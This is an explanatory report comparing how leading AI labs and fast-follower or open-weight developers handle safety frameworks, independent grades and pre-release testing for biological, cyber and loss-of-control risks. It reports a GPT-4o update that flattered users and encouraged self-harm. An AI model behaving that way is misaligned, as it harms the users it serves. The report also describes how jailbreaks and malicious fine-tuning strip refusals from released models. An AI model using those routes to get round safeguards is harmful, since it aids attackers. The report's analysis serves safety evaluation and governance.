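# Safety practices of fast-follower and open-weight AI developers compared with leading labs

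## What is being compared, and why it matters

To keep large AI models from causing serious harm, the companies that train them test for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, train the models to refuse some requests, monitor how customers use them, and decide whether to let the public download them. Companies still largely choose for themselves how much of this to do, and their choices differ.

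Much of the interest in comparing them comes from an argument about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a man-made pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Three companies lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others follow some months behind. The argument runs:

1. A leading lab builds the first model with some dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
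2. Other developers build models with the same capability some months later.
3. Those developers take less care over testing, safeguards and release.
4. The leading lab's caution therefore delays the harm without preventing it.

This report is about Step 3, which is a claim about how companies behave. Company documents, outside tests and release decisions can provide evidence for or against it. The other steps determine how much it matters whether the claim is true.

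In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned of AI systems that their makers could not control. He supposed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world by building such a system, five more developers would be able to do so. If the powerful actors all held back, he wrote, that "just delays this time limit" for learning how to build such systems safely. His usual example of a reckless follower was Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta. He called it reckless because its leaders scorned talk of AI safety, which is evidence about their attitudes but doesn't show what the laboratory did with its models.

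A simple economic model underlies steps 1 and 2. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats an AI model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on computing power. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed sum buys a better model (the "performance effect"), and a fixed level of performance costs less (the "access effect"). Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold. The biggest spender reaches it first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it.

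The model starts from assumptions that its makers later relax. It assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending fastest and publish less and less about their algorithms, both of which lengthen their lead. The model also assumes that each actor uses only what it has trained itself. When a developer publicly releases an AI model's parameters, that assumption fails and the lead shrinks, because anyone with enough hardware has the capability at once.

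Step 4 is too strong, since a delay can be worth having. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that leaders can use the time to build defences. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) credits it with helping to fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month than were fixed in the whole of 2025. Defence may be slower in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that capable models might let attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while defence against it would take years in the best case. A lead of a few months is too short to prepare for a new pathogen, though it is long enough to patch a browser, so followers' carelessness matters most where defence is slow.

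The argument also affects what the leading labs are willing to do. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes this passage and objects that nobody in Washington could name a large enough lead, even though evaluations had shown Chinese models trailing all year.

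### Leaders, followers and open weights

In this report, the leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, chosen because their models have held or shared the top scores on capability measures through 2025 and 2026. For one such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166 points, was level with Anthropic's second-highest-scoring model.

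A fast follower is a developer whose best model matches what a leading lab had some months earlier. This delay is the capability lag. Examples include Meta, xAI and Mistral in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service or a partner's. Open source requires more than open weights. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Not everyone who downloads a model has the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for serving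 it requires 64 or more specialised chips.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months since the start of the year.

That figure depends on how the lag is measured. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calculated for Epoch AI that the lag on cyber capability was six to seven months in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in December and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, estimates it at up to nine months, as the United States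 tightens access to chips and the leading labs make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

It is tempting to treat "follower" and "open-weight developer" as two names for the same companies. They overlap only in part:

- OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before its closed flagship GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index the open model scored about 141 and the flagship 150.
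- Google DeepMind publishes the Gemma models with open weights, though with restrictions on their use, and keeps Gemini closed.
- xAI is a follower, yet Epoch AI lists its Grok 4 as available only through xAI's own interface.
- Meta made its name in this field with the open Llama models and then kept Muse Spark closed.
- Alibaba does both, and varies the terms. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese digest of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes a small Qwen 3.8 model under a permissive licence and a far larger one under a licence that restricts commercial use.

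The distinction between leaders and followers is also blurred. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. In July, Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better at creating software and similar multi-step tasks than anything Google then offered. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore does not settle how followers compare with leaders, because it mixes whether a company leads or follows with how it chooses to release its models.

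### The terms of safety practice

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for, what level of each counts as a threshold, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its framework). Under these frameworks, if a model has capability X, the company must have protection Y in place before it goes further. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 with the evaluation organisation METR, explains that this might work even if the promise is not absolute, because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing, which gives the company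 a reason to hurry with Y.

The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test whether the model can give serious help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or could act outside human control. The developer reports the results in a system card (which some developers call a model card), a document published with the model that describes its safety tests and safeguards.

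Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. Refusal training changes the model itself, so it is included in the downloaded weights. Monitoring and account bans depend on the developer running the service, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can avoid them. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training so that the model never learns it.

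Jailbreaks and fine-tuning are two ways around safeguards that come up often. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model help with a request it would normally refuse, and it leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It changes the model's weights, so it can strengthen the safeguards or remove them. Testers often report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests a model helps with. The testers include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

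### Testing less, publishing less, refusing less

Taking "less care" could mean at least three things. Followers might test their models less. They might test as much but publish less. Or they might release more permissive models, which help with more harmful requests or which anyone can modify to do so. A company can do one of these without the others. For example, it could run thorough tests and keep the results private, or publish a long system card for a model whose safeguards can be bypassed with a simple jailbreak.

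Advocates tend to treat the charges as one. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that growing concern about AI risk among Chinese researchers has not produced safety practices comparable to American ones. It cites a count of Chinese laboratories that publish safety results, tests of how readily Chinese models help with harmful requests, and the frequent release of weights. These facts are relevant, but none of them shows how much testing the companies do. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on their access to chips.

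A case from 2025 illustrates the difference between doing safety tests and publishing them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, measured the danger, and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write, "Perhaps they too judged their release safe", and add that outsiders can only take the companies' word for it.

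When a developer publishes no test results, that is still evidence that it has not tested, and the evidence is stronger when more of the companies that test also publish. Suppose that half of 100 developers test for dangerous capabilities and half of those publish the results. Then 25 publish, 25 have tested without publishing, and 50 have not tested, so a developer that has published nothing has a one in three chance of having tested. If nine in ten testers publish, that chance drops to one in eleven. Nobody knows the true rates, least of all for companies whose regulators and customers do not ask for test results. Counts of missing system cards therefore measure publication directly, but testing can only be inferred from them.

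Publishing safety tests has its own value, though. An unpublished test may stop a bad release, but outsiders cannot check its method or learn from it, and governments cannot use it to prepare.

### Careless on average, or at least one careless developer

The premise can also be read in two ways. It can mean that followers are less careful than leaders on average, or that at least one follower able to build the dangerous model will be careless with it. One such follower is enough for step 4, if its model can do the harm.

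The "at least one" form of the premise is much easier to satisfy. If ten developers are each careful with probability 0.9, independently of the others, nine are careful on average, but the probability that all ten are careful is only about 0.35 (0.9^10). The chance that at least one is careless is therefore about 0.65. With 20 developers, the probability that all are careful falls to about 0.12. For ten developers to have a 0.9 probability of all being careful, each would have to be careful with probability of about 0.99. This calculation assumes that followers are as careful as leaders, so the "at least one" form probably holds even if followers are no worse.

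Yudkowsky makes this form of the argument when he writes that more and more actors will be able to build a dangerous system and that one of them will. Anthropic also makes it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which warns that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

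The calculation's weakest assumption is that one developer's care has no bearing on another's. Developers copy each other. Anthropic recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its own within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. If common rules and habits made all ten developers behave alike, they would all be careful with probability 0.9 and all careless, including the leaders, with probability 0.1. Competition can link them in a worse way. Anthropic's *2028* expects that a close race would push both American and Chinese companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, which would lower the 0.9 itself. Competition could also lead one company to attract customers by being lax whenever the other nine are strict. Each company could still be careful nine times in ten, but the chance that all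 ten are careful at once would be zero.

Depending on how the developers influence each other, then, the same individual odds are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.9.

A single figure for all developers also hides which one is careless. Suppose nine developers are each careful with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.1. The average is still about 0.9, but the chance that all ten are careful is now about 0.09, and almost all of the danger comes from the tenth. Persuading the other nine to be even more careful would hardly reduce it.

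The average form therefore calls for evidence on many developers, and for comparisons of each follower's model with the earlier leading model it has caught up with. For the other form, one well-documented case could be enough, but it has to involve a capable model. A company that does no testing does not complete the argument if its best model is no help with a weapon.

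## Safety frameworks, pledges and independent grades

It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework. In it, the company sets out what it intends to do if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it may end up doing less or more than that.

### From a threat to a decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects passages from 12 companies' frameworks, most of which follow a similar sequence. At OpenAI, the sequence for biological weapons runs as follows:

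1. OpenAI identifies a threat, meaning a path by which a model could lead to severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It sets thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment.
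3. It tests the model with automated evaluations. If those leave doubt, it can bring in experts who try to draw out the dangerous behaviour.
4. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans a release.
5. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Company leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee can reverse their decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit grades nine AI companies on safety.

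These steps constrain a company only if they are linked. If nobody has to act on a test result, the company can release the model anyway.

Other companies carry out the steps differently. Google DeepMind sets a security level for the model's weights at each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It sets a higher level for a model that could automate AI research than for one that could help with a cyberattack. Meta publishes some of the benchmark scores that trigger a closer look at a model's hacking ability, but no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

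METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks. It found safeguards for deployment in all 12, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven companies committed to testing for a model's full capabilities, and a less thorough test can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine elements. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to test for full capabilities and a schedule for evaluations.

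*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. All 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise finds that the field has no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking it to a model's capabilities.

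### Who has published one

The 12 companies on METR's list in December 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Moonshot is not on METR's list, and FLI did not grade it.

Followers therefore differ among themselves, and the differences don't split neatly between China and the West, since Mistral is French. A developer can also release open weights and have a safety framework. Meta's framework specifically covers open-weight releases. Its safeguards must withstand the attacks that are realistic for the way it releases a model, which for open weights include further training by the attacker.

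xAI shows how little a published framework can commit a company to. Its framework of August 2025 has numbers in it. xAI defines a catastrophic misuse event as one with a real risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it sets numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, measured after its safeguards are in place. But FLI objects that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", so that the thresholds do not bind. xAI names nobody who makes the decision. It also writes that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

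The criticism needs some qualification. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, and FLI itself describes xAI's releases as "gated by benchmark-linked thresholds" in its grading sheet. xAI lists steps it could take, such as limiting some functions to trusted users or temporarily shutting a system down, but it does not commit to taking a particular step when a model crosses a particular threshold.

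The history of xAI's framework gives further reason for doubt. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

The leading labs have weaknesses at the same step. FLI notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind has not said clearly which body makes the final decision. But unlike xAI, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, and it requires a written safety case if the model has reached a critical threshold.

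### Who promised one

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two signatories are on neither list.

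All three leading labs kept their promise to publish a safety framework. Among the followers, Meta and xAI also kept it, while Mistral and Z.ai had still not published one by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the pledge, so they broke no promise by not publishing. This is relevant to judging their honesty but not their preparedness for a dangerous model.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai signed a different document in December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments. It comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories undertake to:

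- put a named leader and specialised teams in charge of AI safety
- define realistic baselines for safety risk
- test their systems' security regularly
- take suitable precautions when they release open-source models
- assess more closely how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields"

Much of this resembles the Seoul promise. But FLI's grading sheet lists nothing from the Chinese document on measurable thresholds, audits or board oversight, and one FLI reviewer called such commitments "generic". Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, which is some evidence that these two signatories have acted on their commitments.

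A fuller Chinese framework exists outside these companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" that give early warning of them. Adoption is voluntary, and FLI lists no comparable company policy at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

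Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories whose models pose the largest risks must then supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In December 2025, the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was still urging Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to sign. Companies need not publish the frameworks they send to the AI Office, so Mistral could have one that outsiders cannot read.

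### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The summer 2026 edition of FLI's index covers much more than frameworks. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers the tests that companies have actually run on their main models.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, reported incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers the published policies.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
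- Governance and accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converted the letters to numbers, with an A worth 4, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0. It then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and averaged the six domains to get an overall score. No company got more than a C+ overall.

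| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
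| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(The letters are the domain grades for summer 2026.)

The three leading labs average 2.32 and the six followers 0.75. The lowest-scoring leader, Google DeepMind, is 0.69 points above the highest-scoring follower, Meta, so the leaders' higher average doesn't depend on one unusually high or low score.

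The risk assessment grades are the most direct evidence on whether followers take less care, because they cover work done rather than promises. All three leaders received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four developers received an F because reviewers found little or nothing to assess. One reviewer described "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its model could do AI research.

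The three Chinese followers have almost the same average score on the index (0.74) as the three others (0.77). Removing a single company changes these averages considerably. Without Meta, the non-Chinese average drops to 0.49, and without DeepSeek, the Chinese average rises to 0.88. With only three companies in each group, the index can't show that either group is more careful, but it also doesn't support the idea that carelessness among followers is mainly a Chinese problem.

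The gap between leaders and followers is harder to explain by chance. If the nine places were assigned at random, the three leading labs would take the top three about once in 84 tries. But all three also belong to well-funded American companies and keep their best models closed, and any of these traits might matter more than being in the lead. Meta and xAI share these traits and still score far lower, which is evidence against that explanation, though two companies are a small sample.

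In its summary, FLI highlights Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. The rankings don't show that DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI's 0.52. The average score of the five followers graded in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84, while the leaders' average fell only from 2.35 to 2.32.

The grading itself changed in those seven months, so the scores are weak evidence that followers became less careful. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Meta answered FLI's company survey for the summer edition but not the winter one, and xAI did the opposite, so part of the change in their scores may reflect what they told FLI. Survey responses can't explain all the changes, though, because Z.ai answered both times and its grade for risk assessment still dropped from D+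 to F.

### How far to trust the grades

FLI relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, so an F for risk assessment doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. FLI also can't check what companies do report and has to assume that their official accounts are true.

The survey partly makes up for this, but only for companies that answer it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they average 0.58, against 1.10 for Meta and Z.ai, the two followers that did. Companies that answer may get better grades because reviewers know more about them, or they may answer because they have more to show. But Meta and Z.ai still score less than half the leaders' average, so failing to answer can't explain the whole gap between followers and leaders.

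Some of the 37 indicators also give companies credit for things that are not safety practices, such as answering FLI's survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could test its models thoroughly and still reject that policy.

These two indicators can't have affected the result much, though. They are two of the ten in information sharing, which is one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, the pair would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on both would then add about 0.13 points, less than a tenth of the gap between leaders and followers.

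Reviewers can grade current harms partly from outside benchmarks and news reports, so these grades help show how much disclosure affects the overall scores. Z.ai and Alibaba do much better in this category, with a C-, one step below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. Their low overall scores may therefore be due in large part to what they don't publish. The same can't be said of Mistral and xAI, which got an F, or of DeepSeek and Meta, which got a D-. But xAI's grade reflects reports that its Grok chatbot generated sexual images of people, including minors, and Meta's reflects problems with children's safety. Those failures are serious, but they are weak evidence of how either company would handle a model that could help make a weapon.

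Mistral argues that the index is unfair to open models. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published by Axios, reports the company's argument that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding everything in private. Mistral has a point about one indicator, which rewards companies for preventing fine-tuning from removing safeguards, because a developer has little control over fine-tuning once it has released the weights. But Mistral could have published the framework it promised in Seoul and still released open weights. Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open weights, score higher than xAI.

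Axios also points out that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Severe grading alone would lower every company's grades without creating a gap between them. The panel might still favour companies whose leaders talk about AI risk as it does, and that preference would be most likely to affect the existential safety grades. But the leading labs received two grades of D+ and one of D in that domain, so low that leaving it out would not narrow the gap.

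### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's ratings are a useful comparison because they cover only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria and a second scored those on governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency.

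| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

The other seven scored between 8% and 24%, and the median for all 12 was 18%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest of the seven. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

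Here the leading labs no longer rank together. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead, but Google DeepMind scores one point below Meta and only four above xAI. Stelling and colleagues attribute Google DeepMind's position to wording that leaves the company discretion. They found Meta more explicit about how a threat might unfold and how it would monitor a model after release. xAI matched Google DeepMind on identifying and analysing risks but scored lower on treating them, which covers what a company will do to keep risk down. The lower score is consistent with FLI's complaint about xAI's thresholds.

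Even the best frameworks leave a lot of room for improvement. A company that adopted the strongest provision from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic scores 34% and xAI scores 16%.

SaferAI checked whether companies had made commitments but could not tell whether those commitments were good or were kept, so a company could get credit for a threshold that was far too high. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's new version drops its promise to pause unilaterally. FLI's reviewers criticised that change but still gave Anthropic the best framework grade.

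FLI's grades for the frameworks are not independent of SaferAI's assessments, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators in its frameworks domain and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, although FLI's own reviewers decide the grades. Very different results would therefore be surprising, and the two are close on Meta. FLI gives Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-.

That is the narrowest gap between the two companies across FLI's six domains. Google DeepMind has a C+ for risk assessment and a B- for information sharing, while Meta has a D+ for both. Meta has come much closer to Google DeepMind in its written commitments than in the testing it can show.

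## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

The followers with low grades for risk assessment have left parts of a full evaluation undone, or at least unpublished. Knowing what a full evaluation involves, and why a developer that plans to release the weights has to do more, helps identify what is missing.

### A full evaluation, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a single model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. To choose safeguards like these, a developer has to know what the model could help an attacker do without them.

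All three leading labs follow a similar testing process before deciding whether to release a model. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the tests that eight developers had documented, including those for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the model to do harm and how. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic considered two kinds of attacker. One had little expertise and needed help with the core steps of making a biological weapon. The other could already do advanced research, on the scale of a state programme, and wanted to speed it up. They require different tests because a model that could help a beginner a great deal may be of no use to a state laboratory. A threat model can also leave gaps, and Anthropic ran no tests for chemical weapons on Sonnet 4.5. By May 2026,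 the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covered chemical as well as biological weapons, along with automated AI research and the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own.

Developers cannot test a model by having it help build a real weapon, so they use substitute tasks that require some of the same skills. OpenAI gave GPT-5 long questions about five stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, and asked it to troubleshoot the kinds of mistakes people make in laboratories. Anthropic tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA.

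Developers usually test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic used 23 private challenges, which are less likely than public ones to have appeared in the model's training data. It also tested the model on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, because real attacks rarely stop at one computer. Tests of AI research ability include training small models and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips.

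A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the tester set it up badly. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, so testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a practice called elicitation. They give it tools, time to reason and software that lets it work in many steps. Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions, which it has not trained to refuse.

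Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure, but an attacker who tries ten times and can recognise a correct answer has about a 65% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.9^10).

A raw score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, so developers compare it with the scores of human experts and earlier models. Anthropic also sets thresholds for ruling a capability in or out. A model that beats experts on written questions may not enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. A trial gives more direct evidence if some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. FLI looks for such trials separately.

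Outside testers can catch mistakes that the developer has missed or would rather not find. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5's knowledge of virology and human pathogens. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deception by AI systems, repeated some of Anthropic's misalignment tests on Sonnet 4.5. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI ahead of the other labs on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used outside testers in varied ways.

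The developer then has to decide what the results mean for the release. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and its framework requires safeguards before a model at that level is released. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels that Google DeepMind tested for in biology, hacking and AI research, but it crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

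A developer does not have to start from scratch with every model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, an earlier and generally more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed. A follower could try to make the same argument using a leading lab's tests of an equally capable model. But if the leading lab released its model only behind filters and monitoring, those tests do not support releasing similar weights to everyone.

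### Why open weights call for more

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why tests designed for closed models miss much of the danger of open-weight models. An attacker can use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, as users have already done with thousands of open-weight text models, and to teach it harmful tasks it could not do before.

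A low rate of harmful answers on the day of release is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Testing a helpful-only version is better because it shows what the model can do without its refusals. But it doesn't show what the model could learn from training on a few thousand examples of pathogen research, or from practice at breaking into computers, which testers can find out only by doing that training themselves.

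Unless someone steals the weights, the developer of a closed model only needs to know how much the version on its servers, with its safeguards in place, would help an attacker. The developer of an open-weight model needs to know the most help that an attacker with a given budget could get from any version they could make.

Testers can only estimate this maximum by trying some ways of modifying the model and reporting the most dangerous result, so the estimate depends on their skill and budget. If attackers are better at fine-tuning than the testers, the estimate will be too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved research problem.

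A test of an open-weight model also has to remain valid for longer. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do that for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month of the larger version. An attacker can keep a copy for years and apply methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

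Casper and colleagues suggest that developers release such models in stages. A developer might first offer the model through its own service, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights only if it finds no serious problem. It can then still decide against publishing the weights, as long as it hasn't already committed to a date.

### RAND's review of 37 model families

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for RAND by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches to cover the risks that come with open weights. It also examines how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the first four approaches (PE1 to PE4), and most met none of the approaches in the set.

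The one family that met the standard is most likely OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, and his colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tampering tests before release. If gpt-oss is the one, and if RAND's 37 families include Google DeepMind's Gemma models, then a leading lab also fell short of the standard.

The *Singapore Consensus* also describes malicious fine-tuning as uncommon in evaluations, but it cites Paskov and colleagues and an earlier version of Casper's paper for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

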